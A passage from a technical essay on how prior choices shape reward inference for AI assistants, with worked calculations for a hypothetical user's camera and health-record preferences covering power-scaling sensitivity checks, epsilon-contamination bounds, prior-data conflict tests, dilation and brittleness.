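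Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who used cognitive models to track how language models trade off values during training on human feedback. The choice of starting model had a lasting effect there too, with gaps that were largest at the start and narrowed during training without closing. This is useful support because Murthy and colleagues studied the language models that people talk to, whereas Christian and colleagues trained only reward models.

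### In what sense the starting point is a prior

In Ana's case, the starting point of a fit acts like a prior. Suppose the designer has no explicit prior and fits w and v to her three acceptances by gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that makes the observed choices more probable. The fit starts at w = 0.85 and v = 1.95, with a step size of 0.1. After eight steps, w is 0.365, the same as the Bayesian posterior mean. But v is still 1.95, because changing it doesn't affect the probability of camera choices, so Ana's behaviour can't correct its starting value.

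The starting point stops resembling a prior if the fit keeps running. After 17 steps w is below zero, which would mean Ana enjoys being filmed, and it keeps falling as long as the program runs. A Bayesian prior loses influence only when new data arrive, but a starting point also loses influence with each further pass over the same data. Its strength depends on the step size and the stopping time, which few people think of as beliefs about values.

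An explicit penalty for moving away from the starting weights removes this problem, because a squared penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on those weights. Restricting the permitted changes also acts like a prior. Christian and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation, which allows only a limited family of changes to the network, so all other changes had prior probability zero.

The comparison is even less exact for a neural network. Ana's w and v are separate numbers, but a network uses the same parameters for many subjects, so training on camera preferences can also change its scores for health records. This acts like a correlation in the prior that nobody chose. The starting parameters also come from training to predict text. A high probability for "Freedom" as the next word reflects what people write after such questions, which is at best indirect evidence of what they value.

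The starting model is a prior in the exact sense in one place, the formula for the tuned policy. The formula multiplies the starting probability of a reply by an exponential of the reward, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood. But this is a prior over replies, and the designer needs one over values. The formula can also count the same bias twice. If the starting model gives "Freedom" four times the probability of "Love", and a reward model built on it inherits a score difference of ln 4, then with β = 1 the tuned model favours "Freedom" by 16 to 1.

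Treating the starting point as a prior suggests two explanations for a persistent gap. The preference pairs may contain little information about agency and communion, in which case more pairs of the same kind will barely help. Or they may contain enough information, but training stopped too soon or allowed too little change. A developer could distinguish these explanations by adding a few thousand pairs whose answers differ mainly in agency and communion. If the gap then closes quickly, the original data were the problem.

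### Reward models that express uncertainty

A fully Bayesian reward model would keep a distribution over the network's parameters and output a range of scores for each answer. With billions of parameters, an exact calculation is impossible. Common approximations are to put a Gaussian around the trained parameters, often only those in the last layer, or to train several copies and compare their scores.

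Three of the ten published reward models that Christian and colleagues tested were designed to predict a distribution of scores or to estimate their own uncertainty, but all three were built from Llama or Gemma models and inherit their biases. An ensemble built from one starting model has the same weakness, because its members share that model's biases and can agree closely while all being wrong.

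As with a panel's prior, the range can describe either variety among people or uncertainty about them, and only uncertainty should shrink with relevant data. For Ana, a model that expressed uncertainty might report v as 1.95 plus or minus 4 and w as 0.4 plus or minus 0.5, which would at least alert the designer that the model had learned nothing about her health records. The wide range would not change the behaviour of an assistant that maximises expected reward, because the mean of v is still below 2.

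## Testing conclusions against small changes in the prior

Whichever source a designer uses, the prior could easily have come out slightly different. An auditor can find out whether that matters by changing the prior and seeing which conclusions change. The usual method is to refit the model under a few alternative priors. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), for example, refits a medical model with its original priors, a vague version with 100 times the variance, and an informative version with half the standard deviation and shifted means. Choi and Kim did much the same for reward inference when they compared uniform and Gaussian priors.

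The weakness of this method is that the analyst picks the alternatives. Suppose Ana's designer tries probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 for v = 20. The means of v are 1.19, 1.57 and 1.95, the assistant shares Ana's records every time, and the designer reports a robust result. At 0.06, the mean would have been 2.14 and the assistant would have refused. A vaguer prior can also fail to test the conclusion. If the prior on v were a Gaussian centred at 1.95, multiplying its variance by 100 would leave the mean at 1.95, because Ana's choices contain no information about v.

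Refitting is also slow. As *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the standard sampling algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers.

### Power-scaling

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a check that needs only one fit. It works as follows:

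1. Fit the model and keep the posterior draws, along with the prior density and the likelihood at each draw.
2. Raise the prior to a power α close to 1. A power below 1 weakens the prior and a power above 1 strengthens it.
3. Give each draw θ the weight p(θ)^(α−1). The weighted draws now approximate the posterior under the changed prior.
4. Go back to the original prior and do the same with the likelihood, using weights P(D | θ)^(α−1). This approximates having slightly more or less data.
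5. Measure how far each posterior distribution moves in the two cases.
6. Compare the two movements.

Suppose the designer has 1,000 draws of v, of which 950 are 1 and 50 are 20. Raising the prior to the power 0.8 gives each draw of 1 a weight of 0.95^(−0.2) = 1.01 and each draw of 20 a weight of 0.05^(−0.2) = 1.82. The weighted share of v = 20 rises from 5% to 8.7%. The likelihood cancels out of these weights, so the designer does not have to solve any planning problem again.

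Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few draws carry most of the weight. Kallioinen and colleagues smooth the largest weights and warn the user when this isn't enough. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) varies the power from 1 to 0 to see how a decision midway through a trial changes, and recommends reporting the effective sample size. For Ana, the 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 970 at a power of 0.8 but only 190 at a power of 0.

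Random error in the draws can matter too. With 1,000 independent draws, the mean of v has a standard error of 0.13, which is larger than the 0.05 between the mean and the threshold of 2. Reducing twice the standard error to below 0.05 would take about 27,000 draws. Ana's table is small enough to calculate exactly, but most reward models aren't.

### Reading the result

Kallioinen and colleagues measure movement by comparing the cumulative distributions before and after scaling. They use the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and report its rate of change per doubling of the power. They treat 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard Gaussian, a value of 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles.

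| Sensitivity to the prior | Sensitivity to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate |
| High | High | The prior and the data conflict |
| High | Low | The data are weak, or the prior is strong enough to dominate them |

For Ana's exact probabilities, the measure on w is 0.02 for the prior and 0.14 for the likelihood, so the data dominate. On v, it is 0.82 for the prior and 0 for the likelihood.

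The published case studies show the other patterns. One regression predicted body fat from 13 measurements, using the same prior on every coefficient. This looked harmless, but the coefficient for wrist size had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. Wrists vary much less than waists, so the prior was far tighter for wrists in practice. After the researchers rescaled the priors, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior sensitivity disappeared. Reward features measured in different units could easily cause the same problem.

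In another case, the task was to tell genuine banknotes from forgeries. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, at 0.07 to 0.25, and most had low sensitivity to the likelihood. The measurements separated the two groups perfectly, so the data could not limit how large the coefficients were. This sensitivity to the prior would remain under any choice of prior. Similarly, the choices of a user who accepts every offer set no lower limit on her weights.

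A conclusion can depend on the prior even when its sensitivity score is low. In a study of a treatment for ear infections, the measure flagged an unreasonable prior on the variation between children but not the treatment effects, even though these also differed from those under more reasonable priors. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore call the check local. They also caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear, and advise modellers to look at the quantities they care about. For an assistant, the relevant quantity is the expected value of an offer.

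### The slope of a posterior mean

For a posterior mean, the effect of a small change in power has a simple formula. Let h be the quantity of interest, such as v. Its posterior mean when the prior has power α is

E_α[h] = Σ h(θ) p(θ)^α P(D | θ) / Σ p(θ)^α P(D | θ)

The derivative of p^α with respect to α is p^α ln p. Applying the quotient rule and setting α = 1 gives

slope = E[h ln p] − E[h] × E[ln p] = Cov(h, ln p)

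where the expectations and the covariance are under the ordinary posterior. The slope is large and negative when high values of h are also the ones the prior considers improbable. Kallioinen and colleagues report the slope per doubling of the power, which is this covariance multiplied by ln 2.

For v, the posterior still equals the prior, so E[v ln p] is 0.95 × 1 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 × ln 0.05 = −3.044. The mean of v is 1.95 and the mean of ln p is −0.199, so their product is −0.387. The slope is therefore −3.044 + 0.387 = −2.66. For w, the same calculation gives −0.002, because w = 4, the only value with a different prior probability, has almost no posterior probability.

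| Power on the prior for v | P(v = 20) | Mean of v | Mean predicted from the slope | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.187 | 4.55 | 3.28 | refuse |
| 0.8 | 0.087 | 2.65 | 2.48 | refuse |
| 0.98 | 0.053 | 2.005 | 2.003 | refuse |
| 1 | 0.050 | 1.95 | 1.95 | share |
| 1.25 | 0.025 | 1.47 | 1.29 | share |

The slope gives an accurate estimate of the mean for powers near 1 and an underestimate further away. The auditor can divide the margin by the slope to estimate how small a change in the power would reverse a decision. For the decision about Ana's records, this is 0.05/2.66, or about 0.019, so any power below roughly 0.98 reverses it.

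### What power-scaling misses

A flat prior gives every value the same ln p, and the covariance of anything with a constant is zero. The slope is therefore zero whatever the data, so a flat prior always passes the power-scaling check. For example, if the designer makes v uniform between 0 and 3.9, the mean is 1.95, the assistant shares, and power-scaling shows no sensitivity. Yet raising the upper bound to 4.1 reverses the decision. Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no effect on flat priors, and in the body-fat study they had to replace the software's flat defaults before they could apply the method.

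This limitation is serious for reward inference, where uniform priors are common. The analyses by Brown and Niekum and by Brown and colleagues, for example, would automatically pass a power-scaling check.

Whether a continuous prior is flat also depends on the scale the programmer used to write it. For example, if the prior is flat in log v for v between 0.1 and 20 and the program works with log v, the slope for the mean of v is 0. If the program works with v instead, the same prior has a density proportional to 1/v, and the slope is −6.3. An auditor should therefore report the scale along with the slope.

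Power-scaling can also miss changes in location. Raising a Gaussian to a power changes its width but not its centre. With a Gaussian prior and no data on v, the slope of the mean is therefore zero, even though moving the prior's centre from 1.95 to 2.05 would reverse the decision. The distance measure does change with the width, but the assistant acts on the mean. Kallioinen and colleagues mention exponential tilting as a possible extension, which multiplies the prior by exp(tv). The slope of the mean at t = 0 is then the posterior variance of v. For Ana this variance is 17.1, and t = 0.003 is enough to make the assistant refuse.

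Finally, if w and v are independent in the prior, they remain independent when the prior is raised to any power. The check therefore can't show whether a slight correlation between them would reverse the decision.

### Moving probability between values

Ana's prior on w has a smaller version of the flat-prior problem. The values w = 0 and w = 1 both have probability 0.45, so raising the prior to a power doesn't change their ratio. Halving the power on w moves its posterior mean only from 0.365 to 0.366. But if the designer shifts 0.15 of probability from one value to the other, the posterior mean becomes 0.22 or 0.53, depending on the direction. The assistant would still accept another camera offer with benefit 2 after either shift, but its decision on an offer with benefit 0.4 would depend on which shift the designer made.

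ε-contamination covers such cases. It takes a small share ε of probability from the whole prior and gives it to another distribution. If all of it goes to a single value θ₀, the posterior mean of h changes at the rate

[P(θ₀ | D) / P(θ₀)] × (h(θ₀) − E[h | D])

The first factor measures how well θ₀ fits the data, and the second measures how far it is from the current mean. Statisticians call their product an influence function.

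| Value that gains probability | Posterior/prior | Rate of change in that weight's mean |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 1.41 | −0.52 |
| w = 1 | 0.81 | +0.51 |
| w = 4 | 0.0035 | +0.01 |
| v = 1 | 1 | −0.95 |
| v = 20 | 1 | +18.05 |

Giving 0.28% of the probability to v = 20 is enough to bring the mean of v to 2. The rate also applies to flat priors and to values the designer left out. For omitted values, the first factor is the probability of the data at θ₀ divided by its average under the prior. Adding v = 40 would have about twice the effect of adding v = 20, so the result depends on where the auditor is willing to put the probability. Searching over a set of such priors requires a different calculation.

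Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015), in *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes*, compute these derivatives for variational approximations, which replace the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. The approximation is found by optimisation, which makes its sensitivity to the prior easy to calculate. On a model of microcredit schemes in several countries, the fit and all the sensitivities took 45 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for one set of ordinary posterior draws. For the prior setting they checked, the predicted changes closely matched the changes in the ordinary posterior. The method could suit reward inference because variational posteriors over rewards already exist. But the derivatives describe the approximation, so their accuracy depends on how accurate its means are.

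One can also measure how fast the whole posterior moves as the prior changes. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, derive simple formulas for this rate when the prior moves from p towards an alternative q. Under ε-contamination, the rate depends on the posterior variance of q/p. Under geometric mixing, where the new prior is proportional to p^(1−ε) × q^ε, it depends on the posterior variance of ln(q/p). Power-scaling with α = 1 − ε is geometric mixing with a flat q.

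In their example with 20 coin tosses, the geometric measure was 0.10 for a uniform prior and 3.01 for one that favoured tails, with a more concentrated version of each prior as the alternative, q. They read this as evidence that the uniform prior was robust, but the difference partly reflects which alternatives they tried. Concentrating the uniform prior moves it towards one half, close to the observed proportion of 11 heads in 20, while concentrating the other moves it towards one quarter.

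### Checking whether the data contradict the prior

Power-scaling can show signs of prior-data conflict, and there are also formal tests for it. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) first reduces the data to a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the data's information about the unknowns. For ten identical camera offers, this is the number accepted. The paper then calculates the probability, under the prior predictive distribution, of a result no more likely than the observed one. In its example, the prior puts the chance of success at around 20%. Nine successes in ten trials give a probability of 0.0001, which is a clear conflict, while one success gives 0.74.

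They insist on checking the choice model first, because it makes no sense to blame the prior if no value of the weights could explain the data. One way to check is to look at the order in which a user accepts and refuses identical offers. If the user accepts three of ten, the model predicts that the three acceptances will come first only once in 120 cases, whatever the prior. If they do come first, the user may have learned something or changed their mind, which the model doesn't allow for.

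Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, propose another test. They measure how far the data moved the posterior from the prior, then calculate how often data simulated from the prior would move it at least as far. The two tests can disagree. Under the designer's original prior, Ben, who refused ten camera offers in a row, and another user, David, who accepted three of ten, get these results:

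| User | Accepted | Probability, Evans and Moshonov | Probability, Nott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| David | 3 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Ben's choices move the prior a long way, to near certainty that w = 4, but the prior already gave some probability to people like him. David's result is rarer because no value of w in the table makes three acceptances likely. An auditor should choose one of the two tests before seeing the data, or report the results of both.

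*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents software that reports five conflict measures before the user fits the full model. All five use the same two means and standard deviations, and Penn warns that they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

A conflict between the prior and the data often makes conclusions more sensitive to the prior. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (Al-Labadi and Evans, 2015) compares how well a base prior and the best possible alternative predicted 20 observations. The alternative made the data at most 4.7 times as probable when there was no conflict, and 2,097 times as probable when there was one. But Ana's records show that conclusions can also be sensitive to the prior without a detectable conflict. Every prior on v predicts her camera choices equally well, so the factor is exactly 1 and no test can find a conflict, even though the prior settles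 the decision. Al-Labadi and Evans's robustness results concern how much the data change a belief, whereas the assistant acts on the belief itself.

### What a conflict over values can mean

David's result could have several causes. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* points out that priors, the form of the likelihood and other structural assumptions can each conflict with the data or with one another. With values, it is also possible that the prior describes the population well and David is unusual.

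Different offers can help separate problems with the choice model from problems with the prior:

| Explanation for David's choices | Accepts benefit 2 | Accepts benefit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 2.85, β = 1 | 30% | 90% |
| w = 4, β = 0.42 | 30% | 60% |
| Accepts 30% of offers without reading them | 30% | 30% |

If David accepts nearly every offer with benefit 5, the choice model is probably adequate and his w lies between the values in the table. The auditor then has to look at more users to find out whether many other people are like him. Under the designer's prior, about nine users in 200 would accept two, three or four of ten such offers, the results that score below 0.05 on Evans and Moshonov's test. If about nine do, David is one of the unusual people the prior allows for, but if 60 do, the prior is wrong about the population.

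Checks on hierarchical models need to distinguish the prior on the population from the prior on individuals given the population. Nott and colleagues check the two separately. In *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, Bayarri and Castellanos compare several methods for checking the population level. For power-scaling, Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top-level prior, because scaling both levels changes the individuals' values twice, possibly in opposite directions.

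The right response depends on the cause. If the choice model is faulty, it needs fixing, since more data of the same kind won't repair it. If the prior is wrong about the population, the designer should revise it using other people's choices, because using David's choices to revise the prior and then updating on them would count them twice. If David is just unusual, the prior can stay, and more of his choices will correct the estimate of w, as long as the table includes a value close to his.

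Evans and Moshonov think it is hard to justify changing a prior just to remove a conflict with the data, and prefer to collect more data. They also suggest ignoring a conflict if a noninformative prior gives nearly the same answer. With their example prior for a success rate, guaranteeing that the two estimates differ by less than 0.05 would take about 440 observations, far more than most assistants will have on one user. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes another approach, which is to prepare a hierarchy of priors before seeing any data and move up it until the conflict disappears. This at least stops the designer from inventing a replacement prior to suit the result.

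### Use in reward inference

Nobody appears to have published a power-scaling analysis or a formal conflict check of a posterior over reward functions. The closest example may be *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), which models the behaviour of young psychiatric inpatients with autism. For one of its main parameters, the prior sensitivity was 0.001 and the likelihood sensitivity 0.385, so the posterior depended far more on the data than on the prior. But the model predicts when behaviour occurs and doesn't infer anyone's values.

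The technical obstacles are small. Kallioinen and colleagues still maintain their software, *priorsense* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2026). It is designed mainly for models fitted in the statistical program Stan, but the calculation needs only the posterior draws and the log-prior and log-likelihood of each, which samplers for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already compute. A research group that has saved these could calculate every slope in minutes. If the prior is uniform, however, all the prior slopes will be zero, and the group will have to move prior probability between values instead.

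## Bounding conclusions over a whole class of priors

A slope describes the effect of a small change to the prior in one chosen direction. The designer of Ana's assistant may be wrong by more than that, and in a direction nobody tried. Robust Bayesian analysis therefore replaces the single prior with a class of priors that the designer considers defensible, and computes the lowest and highest value of each conclusion over the class. If the whole range supports the same decision, the decision doesn't depend on which prior in the class is right.

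*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) traces the idea to work by Robbins and Good in 1952. The statistician James Berger became its main advocate in the 1980s. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) quotes his position that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and sampling model would give roughly the same one. Research slowed after the mid-1990s, which Watson and Holmes attribute mainly to new simulation methods that let statisticians fit much more flexible models. Most of the methods below therefore predate reward inference and were not designed for reward weights.

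In Ana's case, the sampling model is the choice model. In *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) considers only classes of priors but says that imprecision in the sampling model is typically more important than imprecision in the prior. Conclusions that vary little over a class of priors can still be wrong if β is wrong.

### Four ways to define the class

Pericchi lists Berger's four requirements for a good class. It should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable with many unknowns. No class does well on all four. The main ones give these ranges for Ana:

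| Class | Judgement it respects | How to find the extremes | Mean of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric range, with P(v = 20) from 0.02 to 0.10 | The form of the prior and a range for its settings | Refit across the range | 1.38 to 2.90 |
| ε-contamination of the prior on v, with ε = 0.1 | A complete base prior that the designer trusts 90% | Put the contamination at one point | 1.86 to 3.76 |
| Density ratio, with a factor of 2 | The odds between any two values, to within the factor | Double the weight of every value above or below a cut-off | 1.49 to 2.81 |
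| Fixed quantiles, with a median of 1, a 90th percentile of 5 and a maximum of 20 | The elicited percentiles and nothing else | Put one point in each interval | 0.90 to 4.50 |

All four ranges include 2, the point at which the assistant switches from sharing Ana's health records to refusing.

A parametric range is the easiest to explain, and it suits experts who disagree. *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) maps posterior summaries across a range of prior settings, so each expert can look up the answer for her own prior. If one expert gives v = 20 a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.12, the designer can report a mean between 1.19 and 3.28 without deciding how to average their priors. The weakness is that every prior in the class has the same form, so in this example none of them allows v = 8.

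The density-ratio class contains every prior that, after rescaling, lies between a lower and an upper curve. In the table, the lower curve is the designer's prior and the upper curve is twice that prior. Pericchi praises the class but says choosing the two curves can be very difficult. For the decision about Ana's records, the designer would have to know the odds of v = 20 to within about 5.6%, because multiplying them by 1.056 brings the mean of v to 2.

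The quantile class fits the way panels answer questions, but it contains some absurd priors. The one with the highest mean puts half of all patients at exactly v = 1, 40% at exactly 5 and 10% at exactly 20. Pericchi warns about such priors and suggests restricting their shape. If the designer requires that the density never rise as v increases, the range for the mean shrinks to 1.60–2.70. But this also rules out the second peak that a small group of very worried patients would produce.

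These classes all keep the choice model fixed. Watson and Holmes instead start from the posterior and consider every distribution within a given distance of it, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This approach also covers errors in the choice model and requires a distribution only for the quantities that affect the loss. For Ana, a divergence of 0.00007 is enough to bring the mean of v to 2. However, no distribution in this class can give probability to a value that the posterior excludes, so a designer who left out v = 40 would not discover the omission.

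### The bounds under ε-contamination

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, made ε-contamination a standard tool. They studied the class that allows every possible contamination and smaller classes that restrict the contamination's shape, for example by requiring the final prior to have a single peak.

Suppose the prior is (1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q, where π₀ is the base prior and q can be any distribution. Let L(θ) be the probability of the data if the weights are θ, and let m be its average under π₀. If P₀ denotes probabilities computed from the base prior, the posterior probability of an event A is

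P(A | D) = [(1 − ε) m P₀(A | D) + ε Σ_A q(θ)L(θ)] / [(1 − ε) m + ε Σ q(θ)L(θ)]

The sum in the numerator covers only the values of θ in A.

Suppose q spreads its probability over several points. The numerator is then an average of the numerators we would get by putting all of q at each point, and the denominator is the same average of the corresponding denominators. The ratio is therefore a weighted average of the single-point ratios, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. The posterior probability of A is highest when all of q is at the point in A that makes the data most probable, and lowest when all of q is at the point outside A that makes the data most probable. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) describes the same fact geometrically, with the single-point contaminations as the corners of the class and the bounds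 always occurring at corners.

Al-Labadi and Evans give the resulting formulas, which they credit to Huber in 1973:

highest P(A | D) = [P₀(A | D) + c × r(A)] / [1 + c × r(A)]

lowest P(A | D) = P₀(A | D) / [1 + c × r(not A)]

Here c = ε/(1 − ε), and r(A) is the largest value of L(θ)/m over A. L(θ)/m is the posterior/prior ratio in the influence function.

For a mean, the auditor tries each point θ₀ in turn and takes the largest and smallest values of

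[E₀(h | D) + c × r(θ₀) × h(θ₀)] / [1 + c × r(θ₀)]

For very small ε, this changes at the rate given by the influence function.

With ε = 0.1, c is 0.111, and after Ana's three acceptances, r is 0.0035 for w = 4. The highest posterior probability of w = 4 is therefore (0.00035 + 0.111 × 0.0035)/(1 + 0.111 × 0.0035), or about 0.0007. Ana's choices reduce the probability this far even though the contaminated prior sets it at 0.19, nearly twice the designer's value.

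The result for v depends on what the contamination may change. Al-Labadi and Evans contaminate the prior on one quantity and keep the conditional prior on everything else fixed. If the designer does this for v, then v stays independent of w, r is 1 for both values of v, and the highest probability of v = 20 is (0.05 + 0.111)/1.111 = 0.145. If the designer also doubts the independence, the contamination can fall on patients with w = 0 and v = 20. These patients fit Ana's choices better than average, so r rises to 1.41 and the range widens.

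| Conclusion | Contaminated part of the prior | Lowest | Designer's prior | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(w = 4) | w | 0.0003 | 0.00035 | 0.0007 |
| Mean of w | w | 0.32 | 0.365 | 0.42 |
| P(v = 20) | v alone | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.145 |
| Mean of v | v alone | 1.86 | 1.95 | 3.76 |
| P(v = 20) | w and v together | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.18 |
| Mean of v | w and v together | 1.82 | 1.95 | 4.40 |

For a larger reward function, the designer has to search for the best-fitting weights inside and outside A, but doesn't have to refit the model for every prior. Cozman reports that a single ε-contamination of the whole prior takes no more computation than ordinary inference. Giving each weight a separate class of priors takes much more. With 20 weights and three extreme priors for each, an exact calculation would have to consider about 3.5 billion combinations.

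### Someone has to say how much anything can matter

So far the contamination could only put weight on v = 1 or v = 20. If it can put weight on any value V, the mean of v is 0.9 × 1.95 + 0.1 × V. This mean is 5.76 for V = 40 and 101.76 for V = 1,000, and it has no upper limit. A smaller ε, such as 0.001, doesn't help, because 0.001 × V also grows without limit.

The same calculation for w gives a finite bound. Very large values of w make three acceptances extremely improbable, so r(w) falls much faster than w rises. The mean stays below 0.43 even if the contamination can be placed on any value of w. In a blind direction, the data don't make large values any less likely, so the bound on the mean depends entirely on the largest value the designer allows.

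At £10 for each unit of benefit, capping v at 20 implies that £200 would compensate anyone for letting a company see their medical records. A survey could show that this cap is too low by finding people who refuse £200, but it can't establish a maximum, since some people may refuse at any price. The designer also has to decide whether one such person should be able to determine what the assistant does for everybody else, and should describe that decision as a value judgement when reporting the prior. With ε = 0.1, the highest mean of v falls below 2 only if the designer is willing to say that no patient has a v above 2.45.

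### Ranges too wide to use, and who picks ε

Critics complain that a class large enough to reflect real uncertainty about the prior gives ranges too wide to use. Pericchi acknowledges that in the extreme case, the class of all possible priors, the range for any probability is usually 0 to 1.

A wide range can show the designer where to ask more questions. *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions* (Moreno, Martinez and Cano, 1996) gives an example in which an expert provides the quartiles of an unknown quantity and the statistician wants the probability that it is below zero. The base prior is bell-shaped, ε is 0.2, and only contaminations that keep the expert's quartiles are allowed. When the observation is 0, the probability's range is 0.21 wide. Asking for one more percentile, at the centre of the distribution, narrows this to 0.087. More percentiles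 in the tails may not help. When the observation is 1, the width stays at 0.14 however many the expert provides there.

The designer can do the same for v. In the quantile class, uncertainty about the middle 40% of patients adds 1.6 to the width of the range for the mean, and uncertainty about the top 10% adds 1.5. If the panel adds a 75th percentile of 2.5 and a 95th percentile of 10, the range narrows from 0.9–4.5 to about 1.4–3.4, which still includes 2. So the reply to the critics works when a decision has some margin, but a few more percentiles won't settle a decision as close as this one.

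Another complaint is that ε is just a further prior in disguise, since nobody can say why it should be 0.1. Moreno and colleagues make the choice harder by proposing different values for different regions, such as 0.1 in the body of the distribution and 0.4 in the tails, where experts know least. But the designer doesn't have to choose. It is enough to report the smallest ε that reverses each decision:

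| Decision under the designer's prior | Smallest ε that reverses it |
|---|---|
| Share Ana's health records for a benefit of 2 | 0.0028 |
| Accept another camera offer with benefit 2 | 0.97 |

The first figure assumes that v can't exceed 20, and the second allows any value of w. People may disagree about whether they trust a prior 90% or 95%, but hardly anyone would claim to trust one 99.7%, and 3% trust in the prior on w is enough. The complaint is stronger for decisions between these extremes, where the critical ε might be 0.08 and reasonable people would disagree about whether that is large.

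### When more data widens the range

An observation can widen the bounds on a probability whatever its result. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) illustrates this with two fair coin tosses that may be related in some unknown way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly one half. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the tosses might always match or always differ.

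It also happens to Ana if the contamination can tie v to w:

| Ana's first camera choice | Lowest P(v = 20) | Highest P(v = 20) | Highest mean of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet made | 0.045 | 0.145 | 3.76 |
| She accepts | 0.044 | 0.161 | 4.07 |
| She refuses | 0.036 | 0.308 | 6.85 |

Any informative choice fits some value of w better than average, so r is greater than 1. A larger r widens the range by raising the upper bound and lowering the lower one.

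This conflicts with Good's result that free information is always worth having before a decision. Suppose Ana is offered a benefit of 4 for sharing her health records. Before she makes any choice about a camera, the offer has a positive expected value under every prior in the class. After one choice, whichever way it goes, the expected value is negative under some priors. An assistant that shares records only when all the priors agree would share them before observing her choice but refuse afterward. To keep the priors in agreement, it would have to avoid observing the choice.

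In a published comment on the paper, Constantinos Goutis replied that dilation reveals uncertainty that was there from the start rather than creating it. This fits Ana's case well. The designer never knew how w and v were related, but this had no effect until the assistant learned something about w, so the remedy is to elicit that relationship.

The designer can also pick a class that doesn't dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that, among classes built symmetrically around a uniform distribution, only density-ratio classes are immune to dilation, whatever their size. Ana's base prior isn't uniform, but her density-ratio class doesn't dilate either. With a factor of 2, the probability of v = 20 lies between 0.026 and 0.095 both before and after her choices. Such a class avoids dilation by assuming that correlations are at most modest, and a designer who has no grounds for that assumption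 would only be hiding the problem.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld knew of a few practical cases of dilation but had no measure of how often it affects the conclusions people care about. They advised robust Bayesians not to worry about it yet, but not to dismiss it either.

### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, prove that some classes of priors give a uselessly wide range of estimates however much data the statistician collects. In their example, the statistician estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The class contains every prior that matches the statistician's beliefs about the distribution's first k moments (its mean, its mean square and so on). For any k and any number of observations, if the observations are measured finely enough, the posterior estimate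 can be almost anything from 0 to 1, depending on which prior in the class is used.

Another of their examples shows the mechanism more clearly. It compares two models given a single observation of 0.5. The models are almost identical, but in a tiny gap around 0.5 the second makes observations a billion times less likely unless its parameter is at least 0.999. Before the observation, the estimated mean is about 0.5 under both models. Afterwards it is still about 0.5 under the first but close to 1 under the second, because only parameters near 1 could plausibly have produced the observation in that model.

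An obvious objection is that nobody would hold a prior built around data they hadn't yet seen. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, and that they see no way to define "too much" dependence without circularity. The statistician Christian Hennig raised a similar objection in the discussion of Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, arguing that Bayesians can avoid priors that look silly. Owhadi and Scovel partly agreed. They said that a prior that follows Cromwell's rule is robust in the long run if the range of possible parameters is bounded and includes the true one, but that the problem remains when the model is wrong. They also accepted David Rohde's suggestion that coarser data restore robustness, though one can learn less from them.

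The theorem gives no reason to distrust Ana's bounds. Owhadi and colleagues point out that inference is robust to small errors of this kind when there are finitely many possible outcomes, and Ana can only accept or refuse. The classes above also keep the choice model fixed, so they contain no model with a gap around her actual choices. A robot that learns from exact steering angles, with an uncertain model of the driver, is more vulnerable to such errors. Hong and colleagues constructed their worst case for continuous actions in much the same way, by changing the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data.

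### Stability results

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves a more reassuring bound on how much changing the prior can change the posterior. The distance between two priors is measured by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The distance between the two posteriors is then at most 2/Z times as large. Z is the average likelihood under the original prior, with the likelihood scaled so that it never exceeds 1. For Ana's three acceptances, 2/Z is about 2.8, so moving 0.01 of the prior probability can move at most 0.028 of the posterior probability.

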